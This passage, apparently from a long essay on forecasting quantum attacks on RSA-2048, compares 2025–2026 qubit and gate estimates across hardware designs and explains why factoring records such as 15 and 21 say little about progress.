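In a forecast at the end of the paper, Gidney saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without different physical assumptions, but added the cryptographers' saying that "attacks always get better". In February 2026, *The Pinnacle Architecture* reported a design with fewer than 100,000 physical qubits, but it uses a different error-correcting code and hardware layout, so it does not meet Gidney's condition that the physical assumptions stay the same.

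Storage has continued to improve under the same hardware assumptions. Hirai and Suzuki (2026), in *Multi-Yoked Surface Codes*, add more layers of parity checks and store logical qubits 1.3 to 1.5 times as densely as yoked codes do. If Gidney's machine achieved the same gain, its total would fall to about 710,000 to 770,000 qubits. Low, Huggins and colleagues (2026), in *A Denser Planar Surface Code*, reach a similar density by packing the logical qubits differently before adding the parity checks, though they did not simulate those checks explicitly.

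Better storage alone can't produce a tenfold cut. If the exponent took no physical qubits, the active data, factories and workspace would still need about 350,000. Reaching 90,000 would require an average of about 58 physical qubits for each of the 1,537 patches and stored qubits in the table.

A result in chemistry is a reason for some caution, however. Low and colleagues applied their methods to a standard problem, finding the lowest energy state of a molecule involved in nitrogen fixation. They cut the requirement 36-fold, to 89,000 physical qubits, with the same error rate, cycle time and links between neighbours. In their earlier estimate, they had aimed to minimise Toffoli gates and had not tried hard to save qubits. "No way in sight" would have been a poor forecast for that problem, though there are probably fewer savings left to find in the RSA attack, because designers have already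 optimised it for size.

The most direct test came in November 2026, when Sharma and Lau (2026), in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, estimated that a machine with 997,192 physical qubits could factor an RSA-2048 number in 2.66 days under Gidney's surface-code model. Their main improvement is to have one lookup return the table entries for two or more primes. This saves Toffoli gates because the algorithm reads the same few exponent bits to find the entry in each prime's table, and the number of Toffoli gates in a lookup depends on how many bits it reads and hardly at all on how long the entry is.

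Sharma and Lau recalculated Gidney's design in their own benchmark and got 3.10 days, which makes their time saving about 14%. Measured against Gidney's published 4.63 days, the saving would appear to be 43%. Gidney rounded up the length of each operation generously, which may explain part of the gap between 3.10 and 4.63. Sharma and Lau also count 36 temporary logical qubits that Gidney's formula leaves out, and they estimate that the original machine needs about 980,000 physical qubits, so most of the margin in Gidney's rounded figure of one million may already be needed.

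For the gate count, the paper uses a stricter baseline, which is the older approach of handling one prime at a time, retuned to be as good as possible within the same 1,450 logical qubits. That baseline needs 3.94 billion Toffoli gates and the new design needs 2.99 billion, a saving of 24%. The saving would be 54% against Gidney's published 6.5 billion, but some of that comes from settings and shortcuts that would have helped the old design too.

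Sharma and Lau say they developed the benchmark, circuits and analysis using an AI-assisted workflow with several agents. AI had a larger part in *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same month, which reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra generated the main improvements. Sharma and Lau adopted several techniques from that paper. The table compares both groups' designs with the earlier ones.

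| Design | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 6,200 | 2.7 billion | 20 million | 7.4 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | 1,400 | 6.5 billion | 0.90 million | 5.0 days |
| The same, recalculated by Sharma and Lau | 1,435 | 5.9 billion | 0.98 million | 3.1 days |
| Sharma and Lau, under a million qubits | 1,450 | 3.0 billion | 0.997 million | 2.7 days |
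| Sharma and Lau, fastest | 2,925 | 0.84 billion | 3.2 million | 16 hours |
| Li and colleagues | 2,485 | 0.98 billion | no estimate | no estimate |

An attack that uses fewer Toffoli gates can take longer. The design with the fewest Toffoli gates in Sharma and Lau's set takes 26 hours, ten hours longer than their fastest, because its lookups are slower. Li and colleagues give no physical estimate, and their designs with the fewest Toffoli gates use many more other operations per Toffoli gate, so it is unclear how much time they would save.

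This type of problem suits AI agents because software can check their work quickly. In *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations*, Khattar, Rubin and colleagues (2026) explain that the parts of such circuits that use the most resources are often ordinary arithmetic, which a conventional computer can simulate one input at a time. An agent can propose a change, test it on thousands of inputs and try again. In a public contest to improve part of an attack on elliptic-curve cryptography, more than 100 participants, most without a background in quantum computing, used AI coding agents to remove about half of the Toffoli gates.

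So far, this searching has reduced the number of gates much more than the number of qubits. Li and colleagues cut the Toffoli count by up to 79%, but their smallest design has 1,306 logical qubits, compared with 1,323 for the smallest version of Gidney's under the same counting rules. Sharma and Lau reach 1,271 logical qubits, with 11 billion gates and a running time of about a week. Eighteen months after Gidney's forecast, the best published estimate under the original assumptions is still close to a million physical qubits.

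### A limit that nobody had proved

A forecaster who relied on the supposed minimum of one logical qubit per bit would have overestimated the machine's size. In ordinary patches of 1,352 physical qubits each, 2,048 logical qubits take up about 2.8 million physical qubits before adding any factories, which is three times the size of Gidney's whole machine.

That minimum came from how everyone had done the arithmetic so far, not from a theorem, and the results needed to get around it were older than Shor's algorithm. Chevignard and colleagues point out that combining known results from the theory of circuits is enough to compute a single bit of g^e mod N in very little space. The main results are in a 1986 paper by Beame, Cook and Hoover on multiplying many numbers in few steps and a 1989 paper by Bennett on saving memory in reversible computation. Apparently nobody had connected them with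 factoring. Combining them directly might have needed an impractical number of gates, so Chevignard and colleagues still had to work out a practical method in their 2024 paper, but the older results were enough to show that the minimum was false.

A forecaster could not have predicted who would notice this, or when, but could have asked whether anyone had proved that each large item in an estimate had to be large, or whether there was just no better method known. After 2019, forecasters also had a specific warning, because May and Schlieper had shown that the machine did not need the full output and had named the missing step as an open question. That would have justified a wider range of possible qubit counts, with more weight on low ones.

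The exponent takes up 1,280 of the roughly 1,400 logical qubits in Gidney's design. The newer designs need little workspace, but they have to store the whole exponent because they read it again for every prime. Storing the exponent takes almost no room in the 2019 design, which instead uses thousands of logical qubits as workspace. No design in Gidney's paper or the 2026 papers keeps both the exponent storage and the workspace small.

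## The 2026 estimates: 100,000 qubits or fewer with different hardware assumptions

Five papers from 2026 estimate smaller machines than Gidney's by assuming different hardware. Most reuse Gidney's arithmetic, so the differences come mainly from the qubits and the error-correcting codes. Each result holds only if somebody can build hardware with the assumed properties.

*The Pinnacle Architecture*, from February, assumes that qubits can connect to distant qubits. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, March 2026) describes a machine made of neutral atoms that lasers hold in place and move around. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (Xue and Covey, 2026) splits a neutral-atom machine into seven modules. *The Pinnacle Architecture with fixed connectivity of degree eight* (Webster,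 Peham and Cohen, September 2026) adapts the February design to chips with permanent wiring. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, October 2026) replaces ordinary superconducting qubits with cat qubits, which suppress one kind of error by themselves.

Nobody has built any of these machines. The last column of the table names one important condition that experiments have not yet met.

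| Design | Physical qubits | Time per key | Error rate | Cycle time | Links | Not yet shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney, 2025, for comparison | 0.9 million | 5 days | 0.1% | 1 µs | neighbours | a grid of that size |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture* | 94,000 | 1 month | 0.1% | 1 µs | distant, changing during the run | a fast enough decoder |
| The same, larger | 139,000 | 1 week | 0.1% | 1 µs | as above | as above |
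| Cain and colleagues, small | 13,255 | about 27 years | just under 0.1% | 1 ms | any, by moving atoms | the 1 ms cycle |
| The same, fast | 102,000 | 97 days | just under 0.1% | 1 ms | as above | over 1,000 gates at once |
| Xue and Covey | 477,500 | about 5 years | 0.1% | 1 ms | moving atoms, linked modules | links of the required speed |
| Webster and colleagues | 120,820 | 1 month | 0.1% | 1 µs | up to eight fixed wires per qubit | a fast enough decoder |
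| Pappalardo and colleagues | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 0.05% phase flips, no bit flips | 1 µs | neighbours, on a two-layer chip | almost no bit flips |

The 10,000 in the March paper's title refers to elliptic-curve cryptography. The paper's smallest design for breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key uses 9,739 atoms, and a faster one would take ten days with about 26,000. Breaking RSA-2048 would take about a century with 11,033 atoms. The table's figure of 27 years is for a 13,255-atom machine, which takes 133 milliseconds for each of the 6.5 billion Toffoli gates in Gidney's algorithm.

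Xue and Covey report 206 days for a single run, but an attack needs about 9.2 runs on average, which would take one machine just over five years. Ten machines running in parallel could finish in 206 days, but they would need nearly five million qubits in total.

### How denser codes save qubits

In a quantum low-density parity-check (LDPC) code, each parity check involves only a few qubits and each qubit belongs to only a few checks, however large the code gets. The surface code is one example, in which each check covers at most four neighbouring qubits and each patch stores one logical qubit. If checks can include qubits that are farther apart, one block of physical qubits can store many logical qubits.

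The main block in *The Pinnacle Architecture* has 510 data qubits and 510 qubits for measuring checks. It stores 16 logical qubits at distance 24, using about 64 physical qubits for each. A surface code patch of the same distance needs 1,151 physical qubits per logical qubit, and Gidney's dense storage uses 430. Cain and colleagues reduce the number further with a block of 5,278 data atoms that stores 1,480 logical qubits, or fewer than four data atoms per logical qubit, not counting the atoms that measure the checks.

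Computing on logical qubits that share a block is harder than storing them. The machine has to measure chosen combinations of them without disturbing the rest, which requires attaching extra groups of physical qubits, called gadgets, to the block. In the design by Webster and colleagues, 66 storage blocks use 67,320 physical qubits. The 18 blocks that compute use 45,396, although they hold only 144 working logical qubits and a small part of the exponent. Preparing magic states and reading the storage takes another 8,104. More than half of the saving over Gidney's machine comes from storing the exponent in fewer physical qubits, since Gidney's machine uses 550,400 for that.

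Compact storage also makes it easier to use more qubits to finish sooner. Gidney's algorithm works through its primes one after another, but several computing units can share one stored exponent and work on different primes at once, because each unit only reads the exponent. The Pinnacle design would finish in a day with about 400,000 qubits, or in eight hours with a million.

*The Pinnacle Architecture* gives this answer to the complaint that a month per key is too slow to be useful. A month-long attack also consists of separate runs, so the machine doesn't have to work for a month without failing. The exponent length that Webster and colleagues chose implies 13 successful runs, so each would last about two days. A failure would ruin only one run. By contrast, the modular atomic machine would have to work for 206 days to complete a single run.

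### Long-range links and fast decoding

The February estimate in effect combines the speed of superconducting qubits with the flexible connections of atoms or ions. The design's gadgets shift position relative to the block, so a qubit must connect to different qubits at different times. Atoms and ions can move to make these connections, but the wires between superconducting qubits are fixed once the chip is made. The headline figure assumes a cycle time of one microsecond, which is typical of superconducting chips and about a thousand times shorter than for atoms.

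Webster and colleagues acknowledge that this "hardware-agnostic" analysis left the question open, and their September paper addresses it. The new design attaches more gadgets to each block in fixed positions and switches on only those it needs. The machine shifts data around the block by swapping neighbouring values, instead of moving a gadget. Each computing block offers eight working logical qubits instead of 16, and a logical operation takes 30 rounds of checks instead of 26. The total rises by about 29%, from 94,000 qubits to 120,820, a modest increase for removing an assumption that chips could not have met.

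The wiring would still be hard to make. Each qubit has up to eight links, twice as many as on a surface code grid, and many of them cross a large part of the block. Each storage block also needs 1,020 links to the blocks before and after it. The paper describes an alternative that adds only 130 links to each storage block but requires about 30% more qubits in those blocks.

The September paper does not address decoding, which must be fast because later operations depend on earlier measurements. Xue and Covey put the decoding time for quantum LDPC codes at about 30 to 100 milliseconds, compared with about one millisecond for the surface code on a single processor core. Both Pinnacle estimates assume the control computer reacts within ten microseconds, which is 3,000 to 10,000 times faster than those LDPC decoders.

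The error rates in *The Pinnacle Architecture* come from a decoder that searches for the most likely set of errors, however long that takes. A fast decoder is outside the paper's scope and is planned for future work. A faster decoder would probably make more mistakes, and if it made many more, the error-correcting code would have to be larger.

The attack could tolerate a somewhat worse decoder. It needs an error rate of about 10^−14 per logical qubit in each logical operation. *The Pinnacle Architecture* projects 4 × 10^−16 for the distance-24 code, and Webster and colleagues project 1.4 × 10^−18. Both projections extrapolate from simulations of logical operations only up to distance 10. The second is about 300 times lower than the first, even though the fixed-wire version has to do more in each operation. The difference probably comes more from the formulas the researchers fitted than from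 the designs, so neither projection is precise, but both are at least 25 times lower than the attack needs.

Xue and Covey were more cautious about these codes because they thought nobody had yet demonstrated even the most basic operations on them. They therefore used the Pinnacle block only for storage and did the arithmetic in surface code patches, which is the main reason their machine needed half a million qubits. They still expected a future machine could break RSA-2048 with 100,000 qubits or fewer.

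### Neutral atoms and slow clocks

Neutral-atom machines suit dense codes because any atom can move next to any other, but they are slow because moving and measuring atoms takes time. *The Pinnacle Architecture* isolates the effect of speed on the number of qubits needed. At an error rate of 0.1%, its design needs 94,000 qubits to break a key in a month if the cycle time is one microsecond, and 9.5 million if the cycle time is one millisecond and everything else scales in proportion.

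Cain and colleagues avoid most of that increase by packing logical qubits more densely and, in the 102,000-atom version, by performing up to 1,160 Toffoli gates at once. They call this version preliminary. It relies on codes they had not yet published and on measuring many logical operators together, which earlier simulations had tested with only about ten at a time.

Their case that the hardware is within reach rests on separate experiments. One group has trapped 6,100 atoms but has not computed with them. Another has run error-corrected operations on up to about 500 atoms, with error rates at half the threshold. Others have replaced lost atoms while a machine was running. No experiment has combined all of these at the required scale. The error-correction experiment also took several milliseconds per round of checks, so the one-millisecond cycle is still a target.

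Cain and colleagues see a lot of room to make attacks faster. Known methods can read out an atom in about a microsecond instead of a millisecond, and atoms that keep moving at a constant speed would not lose time starting and stopping. The researchers think such changes could eventually cut attacks to hours or minutes, but say that fitting them into a complete machine needs further work. They see less room to reduce the number of atoms. Denser codes might halve it, but larger reductions would need a better algorithm or lower physical error rates.

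Xue and Covey leave out the spare atoms needed to replace lost ones. The best current systems lose roughly one atom in a thousand at each key step, so they expect replacement to require few extra atoms but possibly add a substantial delay. Their modules also have to exchange 100,000 entangled pairs per second, a rate taken from proposals, not a working device. They say they didn't make a detailed estimate for a machine that could be built today because progress would make such an estimate obsolete within months.

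### How cat qubits suppress bit flips

Qubits have two basic kinds of error. A bit flip swaps 0 and 1, as it does in an ordinary computer. A phase flip changes the relative sign of the two parts of a superposition, which spoils the interference that Shor's algorithm relies on. Ordinary qubits are prone to both, so their error-correcting codes have to check for both.

A cat qubit stores its value in microwaves inside a superconducting resonator. The values 0 and 1 are two oscillations that are exactly out of step, like two swings that always move in opposite directions. A second circuit makes photons enter and leave the resonator in pairs, which keeps pulling the oscillation back to the nearer of the two. A bit flip requires the oscillation to go all the way to the other one. Adding photons to the resonator moves the two farther apart, so the bit-flip rate falls exponentially with the number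 of photons.

Adding photons also increases the phase-flip rate, because every lost photon causes a phase flip. This rate rises only in proportion to the number of photons, so an engineer can accept somewhat more phase flips in return for far fewer bit flips. If bit flips become rare enough to ignore, the code has to correct only phase flips, which takes far fewer qubits. A repetition code (the simplest code of this kind) takes 29 cat qubits per logical qubit at distance 15, compared with 449 physical qubits for a surface code patch. Pappalardo and colleagues use a denser LDPC code for storage, which takes only 12.5 cat qubits per stored logical qubit.

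Their estimate of 22,593 qubits assumes no bit flips. In practice, they say, this means that a cat qubit should have a bit-flip time of at least 100 years. One run lasts 7.84 hours on 22,593 qubits, or about 20 years of qubit time, so a bit-flip time of 100 years gives about a 10% chance of a bit flip somewhere in the machine during a run. Repeating the spoiled runs lengthens the attack by about 11%.

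No experiment has come close to this. The first to observe the exponential suppression reached a bit-flip time of about a millisecond, and adding photons beyond about five brought no further improvement. Pappalardo and colleagues propose a smaller test problem that would need a bit-flip time of only about two months, but they describe even that as far beyond anything measured. A long bit-flip time in an idle qubit would not be enough either, because gates between qubits can also cause bit flips, and the protection would have to work on every qubit of a large chip.

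As a fallback, the paper considers a bit-flip time of only about an hour. A second layer of error correction could then deal with the remaining bit flips, and the machine would need about 45,000 cat qubits. This seems a better number for a forecaster to use, since the machine would be twice as large but the required bit-flip time would be almost a million times shorter. The assumed phase-flip rate matters much less. Raising it from 0.05% to 0.1% increases the main estimate only to 25,673 qubits and the running time to 3.63 days.

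### Defective qubits

All of these chip designs, like Gidney's, count qubits as if every one worked. Ivezic points out in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* (2026) that Gidney's million-qubit estimate assumes a perfect lattice. Real chips have parts that work badly or not at all.

Drouet, Kolesnikow and colleagues (2026), in *Error correction on an array of superconducting qubits with defective components*, measured the effect of defects on an IBM chip with 120 qubits. Two-qubit gates had a median error rate of 0.28%, but the worst link had a rate of 17%. A distance-5 surface code needs only 49 qubits, but the researchers could not fit one on the chip without including defects. When they ran the code without accounting for the defects, the logical error rate was 4.49% per round. Accounting for the defects in the decoder reduced it only to 4.22%. Changing the checks to avoid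 the bad links reduced it to 2.71%, and removing a row that contained a bad data qubit reduced it to 1.62%.

Defects are therefore manageable, but working around them reduces the code's protection. After the researchers removed that row, one side of the patch had a distance of only four. The repaired code still did slightly worse than the best distance-3 code on the same chip, except in one test where the researchers also discarded runs that showed signs of a particular fault.

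Less is known about defects in dense codes. *Certifying quantum code and circuit distances at scale* (2026) gives calculations for IBM's gross code, a quantum LDPC code with 144 data qubits and 144 check qubits. With the standard order of operations, a perfect chip has a guaranteed distance of 10. One dead check lowers this to 9 in half of cases, and with five dead checks, 12% of chips have a distance of 8 or less. A better order of operations recovers some of the lost distance. The calculations count chips with a dead data qubit as rejects.

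If one qubit in a thousand were defective, only about 36% of the 1,020-qubit blocks in the Pinnacle designs would be free of bad qubits, even before counting bad links. A manufacturer that made the blocks as separate chips could test them and discard the worst, but would need good links between chips. None of the 2026 estimates for chips includes this overhead. Neutral-atom machines avoid manufacturing defects in their qubits because atoms are all identical, but they lose atoms.

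### Who made the estimates

Most of these researchers work for companies with a stake in the result. Both Pinnacle papers come entirely from Iceberg Quantum in Sydney. The March paper's nine authors all list Oratomic, a company in Pasadena, among their affiliations, and nine of the October paper's ten authors work at the cat-qubit company Alice & Bob. Gidney's estimate also came from a company, Google, which builds superconducting chips. The only one of the five papers without a company behind it describes the largest machine, but mainly because it uses surface codes for the arithmetic.

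The companies defend their estimates by saying that the work is detailed enough to check. Alice & Bob's *Our estimate for factoring RSA-2048 with cat qubits* (2026) describes the calculation as "very far from a back-of-the-envelope calculation" because the researchers worked out the layout of the physical qubits. Publishing details does help others find errors. Marcel Hinsche found a technical error in the first version of *The Pinnacle Architecture*, in how the parallel units combine their results, and the group corrected it. But a detailed layout cannot show that the qubits will behave as assumed, and a company's interest is most likely to affect an estimate through the choice of assumptions.

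### Why 20 million to 22,593 is not one trend

In the same post, Alice & Bob describe the estimates since 2019 as an exponential trend, from 20 million qubits to under a million in 2025, with their own estimates following "the same path" down to about 23,000. This is about an 885-fold drop overall. Extending the trend would put the requirement below 1,000 physical qubits by about 2030, fewer than the number of logical qubits in Gidney's algorithm.

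The 885-fold drop mixes a difference between two kinds of hardware with a change over time. In 2023, the company estimated that about 350,000 cat qubits would be needed, when the standard estimate for ordinary superconducting qubits was still 20 million. That 57-fold gap is between different hardware in the same year, so it doesn't measure progress. The cat-qubit estimates then fell about 15-fold between 2023 and 2026, partly because of the same new arithmetic that reduced the estimate for ordinary qubits. Multiplied together, the 57-fold gap and the 15-fold fall account for roughly the whole drop.

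The cat-qubit machine would also take longer to finish, 3.14 days compared with 7.4 hours for the 2019 machine, so the drop in qubits multiplied by days is about 87-fold. Pappalardo and colleagues are more careful here than the company was in its post, and say that their 40-fold saving over Gidney's 2025 design depends on "different hardware hypotheses".

A like-for-like comparison would use the same key, total time for all runs, rate of each kind of error, cycle time, decoder speed and links available to each qubit. It would also count qubits the same way. Cain and colleagues count half as many atoms for checks as other designs would, because their machine measures the two types of check in turn and reuses the same atoms.

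Designs that share only some of these conditions can still have very different requirements. The modular atomic design and the 102,000-atom design assume nearly the same error rate and the same one-millisecond cycle, but the first needs about 900 million qubit-days and the second about 10 million. This ninetyfold difference comes from the error-correcting codes, the number of gates each machine performs at once, and how cautiously each group estimated its requirements.

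For forecasting, it makes more sense to compare the supply of each kind of hardware with the requirement for that kind. The cat-qubit estimate of 22,593 assumes cat qubits with a bit-flip time of a century, none of which exist yet. Comparing that number with the 6,100 atoms in the largest trapped array would suggest that hardware is within a factor of four of breaking RSA-2048, but the estimate is for a different kind of machine, and those atoms have not performed any computation.

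## Why the largest number factored says little about progress

The estimates in the last three sections describe machines that nobody has built. A more direct measure of progress might be the largest number that existing quantum computers have factored. The records usually cited are 15 in 2001 and 21 in 2012, with no accepted advance since. In August 2026, *Demonstrating advantages of dynamic quantum circuits on a hybrid superconducting qubit-cavity processor* reported another way to factor 15.

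### The records and how people inflated them

The first quantum computer to factor 15 was a liquid of specially designed molecules. Its seven qubits were the nuclear spins of five fluorine and two carbon atoms, according to Physics Today's *A quantum computer has now factored* (2002). Another group reported factoring 21 in 2012, and an attempt to factor 35 failed in 2019.

Even the reported factorings of 15 and 21 are disputed. Gutmann and Neuhaus (2025), in *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer*, object that both experiments used "compiled" circuits, which the designers had simplified using knowledge of the answer. Full simplification cuts the qubits needed from eight for 15 and ten for 21 to two for either number. In 2013 three physicists showed how little this proves by "factoring" a 20,000-digit number with two qubits in the same way. Physics World's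 *Shor's algorithm is implemented using five trapped ions* described a later experiment as the first to factor 15 without relying on knowledge of the answer. Gidney accepts the 2001 result for 15. He listed 21 as the record in *Factoring the largest number ever with a quantum computer* (2020), but now rejects every reported factoring of it.

Larger "records" relied on numbers with special structure. In 2012 researchers factored 143, and others then found much larger numbers that the same experiment could factor, including 56,153. In 2019 an ordinary computer did most of the computation for the 13-digit number 1,099,551,473,989, leaving a problem that could run on three qubits. In 2024 a group reported factoring numbers as long as RSA-2048 keys on a machine made by the company D-Wave, but the two primes in each number were only 2 or 6 apart, and proper RSA software never picks primes that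 close together.

Two primes that differ by only 2 or 6 are easy to find from their product, N. If x is the number halfway between them and d is the distance from x to each, then N = (x − d)(x + d) = x² − d², and d is either 1 or 3. So either N + 1 or N + 9 is a perfect square, and its square root is x. For example, 55 + 9 = 64 = 8², so the factors of 55 are 8 − 3 = 5 and 8 + 3 = 11.

Gutmann and Neuhaus programmed this method for the VIC-20, a home computer from 1981. The program factored all ten of the D-Wave numbers on an emulator, and would take about 17 seconds per number on the real machine. They factored 15, 21 and 35 with an abacus. They also got a dog called Scribble to bark three times, for a factor of both 15 and 21, and five times, for a factor of 35.

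The joke discredits the records, but it doesn't show that quantum hardware has stood still. Gutmann and Neuhaus propose a fairer test, in which a machine has to factor ten numbers, each 64 or 128 bits long and each the product of random primes that the experimenters don't know. This test would be hard to fake, but it would also show no progress for a long time. Factoring even a 128-bit number takes more than 600,000 Toffoli gates, based on the leading term, 0.3n³, in Gidney and Ekerå's 2019 gate count.

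Small problems are also weak tests because luck can solve them. Shor's algorithm ends with an ordinary computer checking candidate answers, and when there are few candidates, random ones often pass. In a 2025 joke paper, Gidney factored every number up to 255 with a quantum computer, and the method worked just as fast when a random number generator replaced the quantum computer.

The QDay Prize ran into the same problem. It offered one bitcoin, worth about $77,000, for the largest problem solved with Shor's algorithm on existing hardware. In *The predictable failure of the QDay Prize*, Gidney (2026) says he warned the organisers that luck would contribute more than the quantum computer. The winner broke a 15-bit elliptic-curve key, which the organisers announced as a 512-fold advance. A programmer then replaced the quantum computer's output with random numbers and got indistinguishable results.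 The organisers have since accepted the criticism.

### Why 21 takes over a hundred times as many gates as 15

In *Why haven't quantum computers factored 21 yet?* (2025), Gidney compares the circuits for the two numbers. Each multiplies a running product by g, g², g⁴, g⁸ and so on, once for each bit of the exponent. The exponent has twice as many bits as N, so 15 needs eight multiplications and 21 needs ten. With g = 2, the multipliers are:

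- for 15: 2, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1
- for 21: 2, 4, 16, 4, 16, 4, 16, 4, 16, 4

Six of the eight steps for 15 multiply by 1, which takes no gates. The first step takes almost no gates for either number because the running product always starts at 1. That leaves one full multiplication for 15 and nine for 21.

The one multiplication that remains for 15 is also unusually easy. Because 15 is one less than 16, doubling a four-bit number modulo 15 rotates its bits. For example, rotating 1001 (9 in binary) gives 0011 (3), which is the remainder when 18 is divided by 15. Multiplying by 4 rotates the bits twice, which takes only two conditional swaps. The best circuit Gidney knows for multiplying by 4 modulo 21 takes 41 Toffoli gates, and multiplying by 16 takes the same number, so the nine multiplications for 21 take 369.

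Gidney counts each Toffoli gate as six two-qubit gates, which, with 191 other two-qubit gates, brings the total for factoring 21 to 2,405. Gidney gives a total of 21 two-qubit gates for the 2001 circuit for factoring 15, although the listed parts add up to 18. By either count, factoring 21 takes more than a hundred times as many gates. Gidney adds that running a hundred times more gates requires error rates a hundred times lower. Error correction is the most plausible way to reach those rates, and it could itself require a hundred times more qubits.

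### The sceptic's argument

The argument that quantum computers are not getting closer to breaking RSA-2048 has two premises: that if they were getting closer, they would factor larger numbers along the way, and that the largest number factored has barely grown in 25 years.

Cook (2025), in *Extrapolating quantum factoring*, uses the record to forecast when quantum computers will factor a 1,024-bit RSA key. The record rose from 15 to 21 in roughly a decade, a gain of about half a bit, and at that rate it would take about 20,000 years to reach 1,024 bits. But the forecast depends almost entirely on the curve fitted to the record. If the number of bits grows by a fixed percentage instead of a fixed amount, the same two points give about 500 years.

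The second premise is true, but the first is wrong for machines without error correction. If gate errors are independent, the chance of a run without one shrinks exponentially with the number of gates. The table applies this to Gidney's two circuits and to the 6.5 billion Toffoli gates in his 2025 design for RSA-2048.

| Error rate per gate | 15 (21 gates) | 21 (2,405 gates) | RSA-2048 (6.5 billion gates) |
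|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | practically zero | practically zero |
| 1% | 81% | practically zero | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 98% | 9% | practically zero |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 79% | practically zero |

Gidney estimates that typical error rates fell from about 10% in 1996 to 0.1% in 2026. That hundredfold improvement took factoring 15 from difficult to routine but brought factoring 21 only to the edge of what is possible, so the largest number factored barely changed. Better gates alone will not be enough to break encryption. *Space-Efficient and Noise-Robust Quantum Factoring* (Ragavan and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) cites a proof by Jin-Yi Cai that Shor's algorithm fails under uncorrected noise, even if the noise is small and affects only the final step.

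Error correction changes this relationship once the hardware's error rate is well below the threshold. If physical errors are at a tenth of the threshold, raising the code distance from 11 to 25 takes about 4.7 times as many physical qubits per logical qubit but allows computations about ten million times as long. Samuel Jaques, who charts the progress of quantum hardware, therefore warns of a possible "dead zone" in which quantum computers can do nothing new or useful, followed by a sharp transition to breaking much of modern cryptography. AI progress is easier to forecast in this respect, because the length of the tasks that AI models complete has risen steadily.

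This reply explains why the record could stay flat despite progress, but the record would also stay flat without progress, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recommends tracking the accuracy of a single two-qubit gate. In *And yet quantum computing continues to progress* (2024), he recalls that about 50% would have been impressive in the late 1990s. Google reached about 99.5% in a 53-qubit experiment in 2019, and the best figures he had heard by 2024 were about 99.9%. In 2025 Oxford Ionics announced 99.99% for a two-qubit gate, though not yet in a large machine.

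### Dyakonov's and Kalai's doubts

Some sceptics think the sharp transition will never come. The physicist Mikhail Dyakonov argues that describing the state of 1,000 qubits takes about 2^1000 continuous numbers, more than there are particles in the observable universe, and that nobody could control so many. But describing a probability distribution over 1,000 coin tosses also takes about 2^1000 numbers, and nobody has to control them individually to toss the coins. Engineers only have to control the physical qubits and gates. Small inaccuracies don't have to build up, because measuring the parity checks turns each one into either no error or a definite flip, which the decoder can handle.

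The mathematician Gil Kalai's objection is harder to dismiss, because it concerns how noise behaves in real machines. Kalai doubts that engineers can ever get noise low enough for error correction to work at scale, and has conjectured that errors in entangled qubits tend to occur together. If he is right on either point, real machines might not meet the conditions of the threshold theorem.

Recent experiments count against Kalai's view, most directly Google's demonstration on its Willow chip that a larger surface code has fewer errors. Machines with up to hundreds of qubits, running thousands of operations, have shown only familiar kinds of noise. In *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"* (2025), Aaronson writes that the voice in his head asking whether Kalai might be right "can barely be heard".

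Gidney, who also expects error correction to work, urged caution in a comment on the same post. Google had tested a simpler code that corrects only one kind of error and found that its error rate stopped falling at about one in a million, a floor the researchers attributed to rare events such as cosmic rays. A change to the chip lowered the floor to about one in ten billion. The surface code on the same kind of chip still failed about once in a thousand rounds, too often to reveal even the original floor, so an unknown source of rare, correlated errors could still exist. Gidney plans to declare victory over Kalai when a basic logical operation fails only about once in 10^12 attempts, and gives at least a 90% chance that some group will achieve this before 2030.

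The philosopher Amit Hagar takes a milder position. In a July 2026 exchange under Aaronson's *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail*, Hagar accepts quantum mechanics and does not claim that error correction must fail, but wants researchers to check the theorem's assumptions about noise. Aaronson thinks known physics already makes failure very unlikely, and that failure would be "shocking and revolutionary". Reaching Gidney's target would do much to settle the question, though his RSA design needs error rates about a thousand times lower than that. According to Scientific American's *Quantum computing is reaching its make-or-break moment*, only a minority of researchers still believe usefully large quantum computers are impossible.

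### The 372-qubit false alarm

Small factoring results can also make a threat seem closer than it is. In December 2022, Chinese researchers estimated that a quantum computer with 372 physical qubits could challenge RSA-2048. IBM already had a chip with 433 qubits. The researchers had factored numbers of up to 48 bits with ten qubits, and the number of qubits their method needed grew more slowly than the key length.

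The cryptographer Bruce Schneier at first saw "no obvious barriers" to scaling up the method. In *Breaking RSA with a Quantum Computer* (2023), he wrote that the claim should be taken seriously, though it might be wrong. The method took Claus Schnorr's factoring algorithm for ordinary computers and used a quantum optimisation procedure called QAOA to speed up the slow part. It didn't use Shor's algorithm.

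Critics discredited the claim within days. Schneier added that Schnorr's method works on numbers about as large as the group had tested but fails on larger ones, and that the group had not shown how QAOA would overcome this. Aaronson pointed out that the paper carefully counted qubits but ignored the number of gates, and he thought it would take a miracle for the approach to beat running Schnorr's method on a laptop. The paper's own conclusion described any quantum speedup as "unclear".

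Noise would also have been a problem. The researchers expected to need a circuit thousands of steps deep. If every qubit takes part in a two-qubit gate at each step, 1,000 steps on 372 qubits require 186,000 gates. At one error per thousand gates, a single run would have about 186 errors.

A similar claim, tested on numbers up to 1,363, appeared in March 2026. A reader commenting on Schneier's *possible new result in quantum factorization* (2026) summarised the flaw in the method, which relied on an ordinary computation that grows exponentially with the size of the number.

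### Aaronson's test for 2028

In November 2025 Aaronson called it "a live possibility" that a fault-tolerant quantum computer would run Shor's algorithm before the next US presidential election, in November 2028. When a reader of *Quantum computing: too much to handle!* (2025) asked whether this meant breaking encryption, he answered that a fully fault-tolerant run factoring just 15 would count. After that, he expects scaling up to be mostly predictable, by adding logical qubits.

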